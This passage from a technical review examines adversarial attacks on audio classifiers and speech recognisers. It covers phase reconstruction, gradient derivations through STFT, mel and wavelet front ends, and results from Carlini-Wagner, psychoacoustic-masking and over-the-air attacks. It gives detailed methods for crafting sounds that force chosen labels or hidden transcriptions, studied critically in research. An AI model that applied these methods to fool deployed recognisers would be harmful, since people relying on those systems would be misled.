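Rebuilding the sound removes a quarter of the intended change and alters the three cells that the attacker left alone. If the classifier reports the target once the second frame's sum exceeds 3.4, the attack works on the edited array but fails on the rebuilt sound. The attacker can compensate by making a larger change, since setting the cell to 3.6 gives 3.45 after rebuilding. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop right at the decision boundary, so rebuilding the sound can easily undo them.

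### Consistent and inconsistent arrays

Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, call a complex array C consistent if it is the STFT of some signal. Converting a consistent array to sound and back leaves it unchanged:

$$C=\mathrm{STFT}\big(\mathrm{ISTFT}(C)\big)$$

If an array C is not consistent, meaning that it is not the STFT of any waveform, the inverse STFT still returns a waveform, but the STFT of that waveform differs from C. Applying the inverse STFT and then the STFT acts as a projection that moves C to a nearby consistent array, similar to the clipping step in projected gradient descent.

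Consistent arrays are rare. *Consistent ICA* (2020) describes them as a subspace with as many dimensions as the signal has samples. The five-second segments of Koerich and colleagues have 110,250 samples, but their spectrograms have 220,672 independent real numbers, counting phase (431 frames with 512 numbers each). The consistent subspace therefore has about half the dimensions of the full space, and a perturbation in a random direction would lose about half its energy when the array is converted to sound and back. Computed perturbations aren't random, so they may lose more or less.

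The projection removes part of the change made to a cell, and some of what it removes reappears in other cells. Raising a single cell adds a tone that lasts for the whole frame. If a gunshot begins halfway through that frame, the tone also sounds before the shot, and the nearly silent previous frame becomes louder. On a decibel scale, this side effect can be much larger than the change the attacker wanted.

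Smooth changes survive conversion better than changes that vary from cell to cell, but even a filter causes errors. Marafioti and colleagues multiplied each frequency channel of an STFT by a fixed gain, rebuilt the sound with the original phase, and compared it with the result of filtering the whole recording properly. The match improved with longer windows and more channels, because the gains then followed the filter more finely. The filter attack of Dettmer and colleagues, with one gain per mel band, should therefore lose less in conversion than an attack on individual cells.

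Wavelet spectrograms have the same problem because of their redundancy at large scales.

### The claim that conversion is bijective

Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) call spectrogram and signal "duals (bijectively convertible)". They conclude that an attacker without access to the classifier's internals could rebuild a sound from an altered spectrogram without technical difficulty, and that the spectrogram the system then computes from that sound would contain the perturbation.

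The three-sample example shows that the mapping from waveforms to spectrograms is not a bijection, or one-to-one correspondence. The recordings 3, 1, 2 and −3, −1, −2 have the same magnitudes, and no recording produces the attacker's array.

The inverse STFT recovers a waveform almost perfectly when the STFT is unaltered and includes phase. Koerich and colleagues measured an SNR above 90 dB for this round trip, but they also write that magnitudes alone can't be turned back into sound without distortion. Two of the 2022 paper's three authors also worked on that study.

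The classifier's input in the 2022 paper is even further from the waveform, because Esmaeilpour and colleagues used bilinear interpolation to resize every spectrogram to 128 by 128 cells. With a window of 2,048 samples and a hop of 512, a five-second clip at 22,050 samples per second has 1,025 × 216 = 221,400 magnitudes. Resizing leaves 16,384 values, less than a sixth of the number of samples in the clip. Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new cell from at most four old ones, so about 70% of the original magnitudes would have no effect on the picture unless the software smoothed the array first. Many different recordings must therefore produce the same picture.

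Rounding the magnitudes to 8-bit colours loses more information. The attacker could convert the perturbation to decibels, enlarge it to the original resolution, add it to the full array, and then rebuild the sound with the original phase. This might work, but the paper reports fooling rates only for altered pictures and no tests on rebuilt audio.

### Supplying the missing phase

The simplest method is to reuse the original phase. An attacker who starts from a recording can keep the phases when computing its spectrogram, combine them with the altered magnitudes and apply the inverse STFT. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (2021), which rebuilds speech as part of a defence, notes that original phases give a sound very close to the original, while estimated phases usually add audible noise. Its method still estimates them because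 a defender may not have the originals. Researchers still perturb the STFT and convert it back to sound with the inverse transform. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) does so to protect speech recordings from voice cloning, and limits the changes using a model of what listeners can hear.

Without the original phase, the usual choice is the Griffin-Lim algorithm of 1984, which looks for phases that fit the desired magnitudes:

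1. Give every cell a starting phase, such as zero or a random value.
2. Apply the inverse STFT to get a waveform.
3. Compute the STFT of that waveform.
4. Keep its phases, but put the desired magnitudes back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result stops changing or a set number of rounds is over, then apply the inverse STFT a last time.

*Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) writes one round as two projections,

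$$C^{(m+1)}=P_{\text{consistent}}\big(P_{\text{magnitude}}(C^{(m)})\big)$$

where the inner projection restores the desired magnitudes and the outer one is the round trip through sound. The overlap between frames, which makes most arrays inconsistent, also gives the algorithm the information it needs to estimate phase.

If no recording could produce a given array of magnitudes, the algorithm can't find one that matches it. In the three-sample example, starting from the original signs, the first round returns the recording 3, 1.125, 2.25. Its sums and differences keep those signs, so every later round returns the same recording, and the second frame's sum stays at 3.375. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) states that for artificially created magnitudes, the algorithm may never produce good audio, however long it runs.

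The algorithm can also get stuck when an exact answer exists. With the unaltered magnitudes 4, 2, 3 and 1 and plus signs everywhere at the start, the frames become 3, 1 and 2, 1, and averaging gives 3, 1.5, 1. All the signs are still plus, so the algorithm stops without finding the exact answer, 3, 1, 2. Real phases vary continuously, which gives the algorithm more room to improve, but the starting phase still matters. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) attributes the extra reverberation and hollow, "phasy" quality of speech rebuilt this way to poor starting phases.

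More overlap between windows improves the reconstructed sound. Marafioti and colleagues ran 100 rounds of a faster version of the algorithm on speech and found that quality rose with the ratio of frequency channels to hop length, up to a ratio of 8. Kereliuk's and Koerich's teams both used a ratio of 2, the lowest that Marafioti and colleagues tested.

Converting a mel spectrogram back into sound requires estimating the full magnitude spectrum before the phase. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes the steps: undo the logarithm, estimate the magnitude spectrum with an approximate inverse of the mel matrix, estimate the phase, and apply the inverse STFT. With 64 bands and 257 frequency bins, the second step estimates 257 values from 64. *WaveGuard* uses this conversion as a defence, intended to remove adversarial perturbations from speech while keeping the words. An attacker who rebuilds sound from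 an altered mel spectrogram puts the perturbation through much the same conversion.

MFCCs lose still more information. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) point out that MFCCs typically reduce a frame of 160 to 320 samples to between 13 and 39 numbers. The total change to the sound is then the adversarial perturbation plus the conversion loss, which can be larger than the perturbation. A small change to the features can also produce a large change in the waveform, so minimising one doesn't minimise the other. Gong and Poellabauer mention an earlier attack on speech recognition that altered MFCCs, where the rebuilt speech was intelligible but sounded very different from the original.

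A newer method uses a neural vocoder, a network trained to generate speech from features. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters speech features, rebuilds the sound with a vocoder and measures the speech recogniser's errors on the result. The attack kept much of its effect after a loudspeaker played the sound and smartphones recorded it. This is a much stricter test than feeding an altered array to a classifier.

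### Forcing every genre on the same song

Kereliuk and colleagues built the conversion into the attack. Their classifiers' input was the magnitude of an STFT with a hop of 512 samples and a window of 1,024, which gives 513 values per frame. One type of network had three fully connected hidden layers and classified each 46-millisecond frame separately. The other was convolutional and took 100 frames at a time, about 2.35 seconds. The confidence in a genre was its average probability across all the inputs from a recording.

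The attacker chooses a genre y, a minimum confidence and a minimum SNR. Each iteration starts from the current magnitudes and does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy towards y and take a step of size 0.1 times the gradient.
2. Set any negative magnitudes to zero.
3. Attach the phases of the original recording, convert the array to sound, compute the STFT of that sound and keep its magnitudes, W.
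4. If W is further from the original magnitudes X than the SNR allows, move it back towards X.
5. Stop if the confidence in y has reached the minimum, or after 100 iterations.

Step 3 is a single Griffin-Lim round with the original phase, which they found sufficient in practice. Step 4 computes

$$X'=\frac{W+\nu X}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\|W-X\|_2}{r}-1\right),\qquad r=\frac{\|X\|_2}{10^{\mathrm{SNR}/20}}$$

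At the 15 dB limit, r is 17.8% of the size of X. If W is 2r away from X, ν is 1 and the program averages W and X.

The algorithm as printed adds the gradient in step 1, which would make the chosen genre less likely. The text describes gradient descent, and the attack reached its targets with high confidence, so the code almost certainly subtracted the gradient. Step 4 is also flawed, because averaging two valid magnitude arrays can produce an invalid one. If the limit applies in the last iteration, the network's final classification may therefore be of an array that no sound has. Averaging the two waveforms instead would avoid this.

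The evidence is still much stronger than a test on raw altered arrays would give, because the magnitudes are converted to sound and back before the network classifies them. The next gradient step can then restore some of what the conversion removed. But the gradient does not include the conversion, so part of each step is wasted. Prinz and Flexer avoid this by backpropagating the gradient to the waveform.

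The tests used the cleaned version of GTZAN described earlier and the Latin Music Database (LMD), a private collection of 3,229 tracks in ten genres. For GTZAN, a random forest of 500 decision trees voted on the final label, using the activity of the network's hidden layers as input. The attacker targeted only the network. In the table, accuracy is the average over genres. "Random genre" means that the attacker picked the target label at random from all ten, including the correct one, so an attack that always succeeded would leave an accuracy of about 0.10.

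| Dataset and network | Attacker's aim | Minimum confidence | SNR limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN, single frames | Random genre | 0.9 | 15 dB | 0.49 | Chance level | 23.0 dB |
| LMD, convolutional | Random genre | 0.9 | 15 dB | 0.63 | 0.41 | 15.8 dB |
| LMD, convolutional | Random genre | 0.5 | None in effect | 0.63 | 0.28 | 11.2 dB |
| LMD, single frames | Always wrong | 0.5 | None in effect | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
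| LMD, convolutional | Always wrong | 0.5 | None in effect | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |

Kereliuk and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more robust. The louder perturbations support this, but the failures without an SNR limit are ambiguous. With no limit on changes to the sound, an attacker can in principle turn any song into a different one, so a failure shows that the search ended before finding a change that worked. The attack used the same step size and 100 iterations on both networks, and a longer search might have lowered the 0.21. Retraining on altered examples made almost no difference.

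These accuracies show how often the classifier was wrong, not how often it reported the chosen genre. The clearest targeted result comes from an attempt to make the single-frame network assign each of the ten GTZAN genres to each of ten 30-second excerpts. With a minimum confidence of 0.5, every attempt succeeded. With 0.9, the only failure was labeling Willie Nelson's "A Horse Called Music" as blues. The strength of the perturbation needed varied greatly between songs. Getting the network to label a Simian Mobile Disco track as pop with a confidence of 0.5 took a perturbation at 47 dB SNR. The Willie Nelson song needed one at 21 dB, about 400 times as powerful relative to the music.

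The changes were audible, unlike the imperceptible ones in the image experiments that inspired the work. Kereliuk and colleagues describe the distortion as very minor and say that pitch, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed exactly the same. The largest differences were at high frequencies. In one example, a perturbation at 21.1 dB SNR changed the classifier's label for the finale of a Mozart symphony from classical to reggae.

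### Rebuilt music and a different network

Koerich and colleagues ran untargeted FGSM and BIM attacks on the spectrogram network described earlier, then used the original phase to rebuild sound from the altered STFT arrays. They fed this sound to a different classifier, a one-dimensional convolutional network that works on waveforms. Its first layer is a fixed bank of filters modelled on the ear.

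All the attacks in the table used GTZAN. The figures are per-track accuracies. The spectrogram network classifies a track by majority vote over its segments, and the waveform network does so by summing the segments' class scores.

| Network and input | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, STFT arrays | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Spectrogram network, mel arrays | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
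| Waveform network, sound rebuilt from STFT arrays | 78.29% | 27.91% | 33.35% |

Converting spectrograms back into sound did not by itself lower the waveform network's score, which was 77.99% on the original recordings and 78.29% on sound rebuilt from unaltered spectrograms. The drop on sound rebuilt from altered spectrograms therefore came from the perturbations.

But they never fed the rebuilt sound back to the spectrogram network. That network's 11.58% applies to altered arrays, most of which probably match no recording, and the waveform network's 27.91% doesn't measure how much of the attack would survive a second STFT. One more run, with the rebuilt sound as input to the spectrogram network, would have measured this. BIM probably pushed the examples some way past the decision boundary, so a good part of its effect might have survived, but this is a guess.

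The waveform network's accuracy may have dropped because the perturbations added noise, not because the attack carried over. BIM did more damage than FGSM to the network it was computed on, but less to the waveform network. The loudness of the perturbations may explain this reversal. The SNR averaged 14.6 dB for FGSM and 20.2 dB for BIM, so FGSM's perturbation had about 3.6 times the power. A test with random noise at the same SNR would have separated the two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

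Koerich and colleagues didn't test sound rebuilt from the altered mel spectrograms, because even unaltered ones sounded very noisy after Griffin-Lim, with a mean SNR of 8.7 dB against the original recording. SNR exaggerates phase errors (a recording with every sample's sign reversed sounds the same but has an SNR of −6 dB), but here the noise was plainly audible. The mel attacks' high SNRs, 42.7 and 44.2 dB, compare the altered sound with the noisy rebuilt version of the unaltered one, and they call these figures misleading. The high SNRs could also mean that little of the perturbation was left in the sound.

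For the STFT attacks, four people listened to pairs of original and altered music on desktop speakers. On average, they heard a difference in every pair. Koerich and colleagues, however, had cited earlier work that put the threshold of audibility at 20 dB, about the average for BIM. Most listeners described a small background noise that did not change the genre they heard.

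## Computing the attack on the waveform itself

An attacker can avoid rebuilding sound from an altered spectrogram by changing the samples directly and treating the spectrogram computation as the first layers of the network. With S as the function that turns a waveform into a spectrogram, the targeted problem becomes

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J\big(S(a+\delta),\,t\big),\qquad t\neq y$$

where δ is now a list of changes to the samples of the recording a. The program recomputes the spectrogram after every step, so the network only classifies arrays that belong to an actual sound. The attacker doesn't have to supply a phase or worry about consistency.

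In the earlier example, with the recording 3, 1, 2, the classifier reported the target once the sum of the second frame exceeded 3.4. That sum is the second sample plus the third, so its gradient with respect to the three samples is 0, 1, 1, and raising those two samples by just over 0.2 each is enough. Editing the spectrogram more strongly and rebuilding the sound can also bring the sum to 3.4, but it changes the two samples by 0.13 and 0.27, a perturbation about 5% larger in the L2 norm and a third larger in the L∞ norm than changing the samples directly.

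### The gradient, layer by layer

A typical log-mel classifier computes

$$A=\mathrm{STFT}(a),\quad M=|A|,\quad E=FM,\quad L=\ln E,\quad x=\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where F is the matrix of mel band weights, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Backpropagation through the network gives g_x, the gradient of the loss with respect to the array x. An attack on the spectrogram would stop there. An attack on the waveform continues with the chain rule:

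$$g_L=\frac{g_x}{\sigma},\qquad g_E=\frac{g_L}{E},\qquad g_M=F^{\mathsf T}g_E,\qquad g_A=g_M\,\frac{A}{|A|}$$

$$g_a[n]=\sum_u w[n-uH]\;\mathrm{Re}\sum_k g_A[k,u]\,e^{\,j2\pi k(n-uH)/N}$$

Normalisation only rescales the gradient, because subtracting a mean doesn't change any slope. The logarithm divides each entry of the gradient by the band's value, so a small absolute change has more effect in a quiet band. If the classifier uses decibels of power instead of the natural logarithm, the gradient is about 4.34 times larger.

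The mel matrix adds up weighted frequency bins to form bands, and multiplying by its transpose passes each band's gradient back to the bins that contributed to it. If a bin has a weight of 0.7 in one band and 0.3 in the next, and the bands' gradients are 0.5 and −0.1, the bin receives 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. The attacker therefore doesn't need to estimate 257 magnitudes from 64 bands. MFCCs require only one more transposed matrix, for the cosine transform.

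Backpropagating through the magnitude step restores the phase. Suppose a bin holds X = 3 + 4i, with magnitude 5, and the incoming gradient is 0.2. Dividing X by its magnitude gives the direction 0.6 + 0.8i, so the gradient for the complex bin is 0.2·(0.6 + 0.8i) = 0.12 + 0.16i. Moving X by 0.1 in that direction gives 3.06 + 4.08i, which has magnitude 5.1 and raises the loss by about 0.02. Moving X by 0.1 at right angles to it only raises the magnitude to about 5.001, so the loss hardly changes.

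The last formula is the adjoint of the STFT, its conjugate transpose. It turns each bin's gradient into a cosine at the bin's frequency, multiplied by the same window as before. If X belongs to bin 10 of a 512-sample frame, its contribution to the gradient at sample l of the frame is 0.2·w[l]·cos(2π·10·l/512 + 53°), where 53° is the phase of 3 + 4i. A targeted attack subtracts this cosine, which makes the component quieter. The adjoint resembles the inverse STFT, but it adds overlapping frames without averaging them.

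### The same calculation for wavelets

For a wavelet spectrogram |W(s,n)|, the steps down to the magnitude are similar, and a coefficient of 3 + 4i with an incoming gradient of 0.2 again gives 0.12 + 0.16i. Write q(s,n) for these complex gradients. The gradient at sample n′ is then

$$g_a[n']=\mathrm{Re}\sum_s\sum_n q(s,n)\;\psi\!\left(\frac{(n'-n)\,\delta t}{s}\right)$$

Each coefficient adds one copy of the wavelet, short at small scales and long at large ones. The forward transform is a correlation, which slides the wavelet along the recording and measures how well the two match at each position. For the complex Morlet wavelet, reversing time has the same effect as taking the complex conjugate, so the backward step is also a correlation with the wavelet, applied to q instead of the recording. The program can therefore compute the backward step by running its forward transform on q at each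 scale, adding the results and keeping the real part.

This shortcut fails for the Haar wavelet, a step up followed by an equal step down, which Esmaeilpour and colleagues also tried as a basis for their spectrograms. The Haar wavelet changes sign when reversed in time, so an attacker who reused the forward transform would get the gradient with the wrong sign and move away from the target. Automatic differentiation software avoids the mistake because it derives the adjoint from the forward code.

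The sum also takes into account the correlations that Torrence and Compo described at large scales, where neighbouring coefficients correspond to nearly the same long wavelet. If the network's gradient would raise one coefficient and lower its neighbour by the same amount, their contributions to the samples almost cancel. The attack therefore doesn't take a large step towards a pattern that no recording could produce.

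### Where the gradient fails

A/|A| is 0/0 at zero magnitude, which occurs in digital silence such as the zeros used to pad a short clip. Depending on how the software computes the magnitude, the result is zero or an invalid number, and one invalid bin makes the gradient invalid for every sample in its frame. The usual fix is to compute √(|A|² + η) with a tiny η, which gives a gradient of zero at A = 0. Squared magnitudes also have zero gradient there because their derivative is proportional to A. The gradient is then zero throughout a long silent passage, so an attack that starts from the unaltered recording can't change that passage, but one that starts from a randomly perturbed copy can.

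Decibel floors cause a similar problem. Many programs raise every value more than, say, 80 dB below the loudest to that floor. A cell at −95 dB might help the attack if it rose to −60 dB, but its gradient is zero because a tiny increase leaves it below the floor. Rounding to 8-bit grey levels is worse, since it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. To attack the classifiers in the 2022 environmental-sound paper from the waveform, an attacker would have to replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation during backpropagation.

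Taking the logarithm creates the opposite problem for very quiet bins. The slope of the natural logarithm is 100,000 at a magnitude of 0.00001, compared with 1 at a magnitude of 1, so quiet bins can dominate the gradient. The slope is also accurate only for very small changes. Extrapolating from it, adding 0.001 to the quiet magnitude would raise the logarithm by 100, but the actual rise is 4.6. Reductions can also overshoot. Subtracting 12 from a component of size 5 reverses its phase and makes it louder, with a magnitude of 7. Small steps help, which is one reason to expect a single large step to do badly on waveforms.

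### The attack on speech recognition

The method comes from speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes speech from mel-frequency cepstral features. They differentiated through the network and the feature computation back to the 16-bit samples, and solved

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(a+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_a(\delta)\le\tau$$

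Here t is a whole phrase, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of its total probability over all the ways of aligning its letters with the audio frames. dB_a(δ) is the peak level of the perturbation relative to that of the recording. The procedure lowers τ after each successful attack and stops when the attack no longer finds a solution.

The experiment used 100 recordings, with ten random wrong transcriptions as targets for each, and allowed up to 5,000 iterations per attempt. Every attempt produced the exact target phrase, at a mean perturbation level of −31 dB. This level compares the perturbation's peak with the speech's peak, whereas SNR compares their average power. If the speech averages 15 dB below its own peak and the perturbation averages 10 dB below its peak, a level of −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of only 26 dB.

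Once the alignment was fixed, applying a margin loss to each letter reduced the mean perturbation level to −38 dB, but the result worked reliably only with the simplest decoding method. The printed formula for the margin has the wrong sign, since it is positive when the correct letter leads, but the accompanying text describes it correctly. Starting from classical music instead of speech took 20,000 iterations and a louder perturbation, averaging −20 dB.

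Making the network transcribe nothing was easier than making it transcribe a chosen phrase, and worked at levels below −45 dB. Ntalampiras found the opposite for gunshots and car crashes, which were harder to hide than to fake. The tasks differ, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that his hiding attacks were too weak.

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether a single gradient step would be enough. The loss at first fell faster in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method than along the straight line to a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off far above the value needed for the target phrase. They attributed this to the nonlinearity of the cepstral features and the recurrent network. A single step could still cause untargeted transcription errors.

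Random noise too weak to affect ordinary speech recognition removed the target phrase from the quietest examples. Optimising the perturbation to withstand noise at −30 dB made it work again, but it had to be about 10 dB louder. To withstand MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. The optimisation for MP3 ran the real compression in the forward pass and treated it as having no effect in the backward pass. The same method would work for rounding a spectrogram image to grey levels. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

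### Twelve instruments and four attacks

Prinz and Flexer adapted the method to a classifier of musical sounds. They used 799 recordings, each 0.3 to 29 seconds long and labelled with one of 12 classes, such as accordion, bass drum, gong or female singing. They trained a convolutional network on 599 of them and attacked it on the other 200, which it had classified with an accuracy of 0.835. The network's front end computes an STFT with a window of 2,048 samples, reduces it to 100 mel bands, converts these to decibels and normalises each band. Isolated notes mask less noise than dense music does, so the attack's noise had to be quieter to go unnoticed.

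The two untargeted attacks were FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) with a random start. The two targeted attacks used a random class other than the network's original prediction. One was an adaptation of the speech attack with cross-entropy as the loss:

$$L=\|\delta\|_2^2+\alpha\,J\big(S(a+\delta),\,t\big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

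The other, called Multi-Scale C&W, replaced the squared norm with the sum of the differences between the original and altered sounds' spectra, in both magnitude and log magnitude, for six window lengths from 64 to 2,048 samples. The short windows capture timing and the long ones capture pitch, and the logarithm gives weight to noise in quiet passages.

All the iterative attacks stopped at the first success or after 500 iterations. For each attack, a grid search picked the settings with the highest average SNR, once among those that found at least 150 adversarial examples and again among those that found at least 180. FGSM found at most 179, so the table gives that result instead. SNR, iterations and confidence are reported only for successful examples. The values for the three attacks other than FGSM are averages over five runs.

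| Required successes | Attack | Found, of 200 | Accuracy after | Mean SNR | Median iterations | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | FGSM, untargeted | 153 | 0.250 | −7.74 dB | 1 | 0.72 |
| 150 | PGD, untargeted | 151.8 | 0.171 | 40.13 dB | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 150 | C&W, targeted | 153.2 | 0.201 | 44.23 dB | 51.4 | 0.45 |
| 150 | Multi-Scale C&W, targeted | 163.6 | 0.167 | 43.82 dB | 71.6 | 0.44 |
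| 180 | FGSM, untargeted | 179 | 0.130 | −24.83 dB | 1 | 0.86 |
| 180 | PGD, untargeted | 190.8 | 0.026 | 16.47 dB | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 180 | C&W, targeted | 180.2 | 0.094 | 42.98 dB | 66.1 | 0.44 |
| 180 | Multi-Scale C&W, targeted | 196.4 | 0.024 | 39.49 dB | 22.6 | 0.49 |

FGSM did not produce useful adversarial examples. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −7.74 dB, the perturbation has about six times the power of the recording, and at −24.83 dB about 300 times, which Prinz and Flexer concede leaves no meaningful example. They describe perturbations at around 40 dB as barely perceptible or as quiet high-frequency noise. They provide recordings for readers to judge but did not run a listening test.

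The targeted attack has a higher SNR than PGD (44.23 dB against 40.13 dB), but this doesn't show that forcing a chosen class is easier than causing any error, because only the targeted attacks penalise large perturbations. By the printed update, C&W stops increasing the change to a sample once 2|δ| exceeds α times the sample's gradient, so it concentrates the change where it helps most. PGD starts with noise on every sample and keeps changing each one until the attack succeeds or the sample reaches ±ε. A fair comparison would use an untargeted attack with the size penalty, which couldn't do worse than the targeted attack if its search were equally good.

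The selected settings also differ. When the requirement rose from 150 examples to 180, PGD's SNR dropped by almost 24 dB, while C&W's dropped by just over 1 dB. PGD then found 190.8 examples, well above the requirement, with a median of only two iterations. Its grid probably had no setting between one that made quiet perturbations but found too few examples and one that made loud perturbations and found more than required.

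Each average also covers a different set of recordings, because it excludes those on which the attack failed. An attack therefore looks quieter when it succeeds only on the easy recordings. The highest average SNR in the search was 64.26 dB, for a Multi-Scale C&W setting that succeeded on three recordings. The best C&W setting reached 46.87 dB on 52 recordings.

Confidence is low because the attack stops at its first success. The speech attack shrank its perturbation after succeeding, but Prinz and Flexer left out this step, so their SNRs probably aren't the best this kind of attack could reach.

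With "accordion" as the fixed target, C&W failed on four recordings and Multi-Scale C&W failed on seven, the latter with an average SNR of 37.6 dB. The median number of iterations was 29 for C&W and 33 for Multi-Scale C&W. The average confidence was 0.44 for both, and the SNR varied between recordings with a standard deviation of nearly 11 dB. C&W needed fewer iterations and succeeded more often with this hard target than with random targets, probably because the settings were different and allowed louder perturbations.

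White noise served as a control. At an average SNR of 42.16 dB, close to that of the targeted attacks, it lowered the accuracy from 0.835 to 0.79, equivalent to nine recordings out of 200. The targeted attacks lowered it to about 0.2 or less, so noise of that strength doesn't by itself explain the drop. But the computed perturbations may not spread their energy evenly over all frequencies as white noise does, so noise with the same spectrum as the perturbations would have been a stricter test.

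### Examples undone by a change of volume

Esmaeilpour and colleagues report a much weaker result for waveform attacks on environmental sound. They trained several "end-to-end ConvNets" on random batches of their datasets, and targeted and untargeted attacks reduced the networks' performance by 30% on average. Multiplying the adversarial recordings by a small random number restored the correct labels. They conclude that adversarial waveforms, unlike adversarial spectrograms, don't withstand any further disturbance.

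They describe the experiment in a single paragraph that doesn't name the networks or the attacks, or give the perturbation limits or the number of iterations. The 30% could be a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. "End-to-end" most likely means that the networks read raw samples, in which case the attacks didn't pass through a spectrogram. The 30% is reported in too little detail to outweigh the documented fall from 0.835 to 0.024 in the instrument experiment.

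The rescaling result is plausible, but closeness to a decision boundary explains it more simply than a general weakness of waveform attacks does. Multiplying a recording by 0.9 lowers every cell of its decibel spectrogram by 0.9 dB, and the input to a network that takes raw samples changes in a comparably uniform way. An ordinary recording usually keeps its label because it is far from a boundary, but an adversarial example can cross back if the attack stopped just past the boundary. Altered spectrograms can cross back for the same reason, but the paper reports no rescaling test on them.

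An attacker who expects a change of volume can prepare for it by minimising the average loss over random gains r:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[J\big(S(r\,(a+\delta)),\,t\big)\big]$$

The program draws a new gain at each iteration. Carlini and Wagner did the equivalent for random noise, and a gain is a simpler disturbance. The perturbation would have to be louder, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. If the classifier normalises the volume of each recording first, rescaling is no defence because it has no effect.

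### Limits based on hearing

A waveform attack produces a real sound at every step, so it can limit the perturbation by what people hear instead of by an overall SNR. A loud tone hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to discard inaudible detail. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to limit the energy added at each time and frequency to what listeners would hardly notice. They also backpropagated through the frames, the Fourier transform and the logarithm. The attack hid a chosen command in up to 98% of cases, in under two minutes for a ten-second file. Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings understood only the original speech, so the command was hidden, but the recordings may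 still have contained audible noise.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) puts the hearing threshold into the loss. The method finds the audible peaks in each frame's spectrum that are the strongest within half a Bark, a unit of pitch that follows the ear's frequency resolution. Each peak raises the threshold around it. By the paper's formulas, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises it to about 62 dB at the same frequency, 46 dB one Bark higher (roughly 1,165 Hz) and 35 dB one Bark lower. A perturbation has to stay below these levels for the tone to mask it.

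Adding the thresholds of all the peaks to the threshold in silence gives θ(k) for each frequency bin. With p_δ(k) as the level of the perturbation on the same decibel scale, the penalty for a frame is

$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{N/2+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N/2}\max\{\,p_\delta(k)-\theta(k),\;0\,\}$$

Inaudible energy adds nothing to the penalty, so reducing it further has no benefit. In the earlier example of a dog bark over faint background noise, a 40 dB SNR limit allows an audible hiss after the bark. The penalty would instead push the perturbation into the bark itself.

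Minimising the penalty from the start proved difficult, so Qin and colleagues split the attack into two stages. The first stage runs for 1,000 iterations and uses sign steps within a shrinking L∞ limit to find a perturbation that produces the target phrase. The second runs for 4,000 iterations without that limit and minimises the recognition loss plus α times the penalty. The program multiplies α by 1.2 every 20 iterations if the attack is succeeding, and by 0.8 every 50 iterations if it is failing. Qin and colleagues also removed the logarithm from the penalty because the logarithm could make backpropagation unstable.

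All 1,000 attacks on the Lingvo speech recogniser produced the exact target sentence. When listeners heard one recording at a time, they reported noise in 19% of the originals, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, though, listeners judged the original more natural than the masked version 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The masked attacks can therefore fairly be called imperceptible only when the listener has no original to compare them with.

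None of these examples worked in simulated rooms with echoes. A version optimised over random rooms kept the masking penalty and reached the target in about half of cases. Listeners heard noise in 83% of those recordings.

Researchers still use such penalties. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) subtracts a matrix of hearing thresholds from the perturbation's spectrogram, sets negative values to zero and penalises the L2 norm of what remains. It also shifts the audio randomly in time at every iteration so that the attack can survive being played through a portable speaker and recorded by a laptop's microphone. The speech experiments suggest that masking would also help against classifiers of environmental sound, but this wasn't tested. Barks and gunshots are followed by long quiet stretches, which have little sound to mask a perturbation.

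### Transformers and fast generators

Recent work has moved to larger classifiers. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* compares standard attacks with a trained generator on three tasks. The generator produces the altered sound in one pass. A codec first compresses the recording into a short array of numbers. The generator changes this array according to the target class, and the codec's decoder turns it back into a waveform. To train the generator, the researchers backpropagated through the classifier, a differentiable log-mel front end and the decoder. The table gives the targeted success rates.

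| Attack | Audio Spectrogram Transformer, 35 spoken words | CNN14, UrbanSound8K | CNN14, ten urban scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.63% | 12.16% | 14.67% |
| PGD, 10 iterations | 12.63% | 30.21% | 77.27% |
| C&W, 50 iterations | 66.22% | 92.21% | 96.65% |
| Codec generator | 77.65% | 97.17% | 94.07% |

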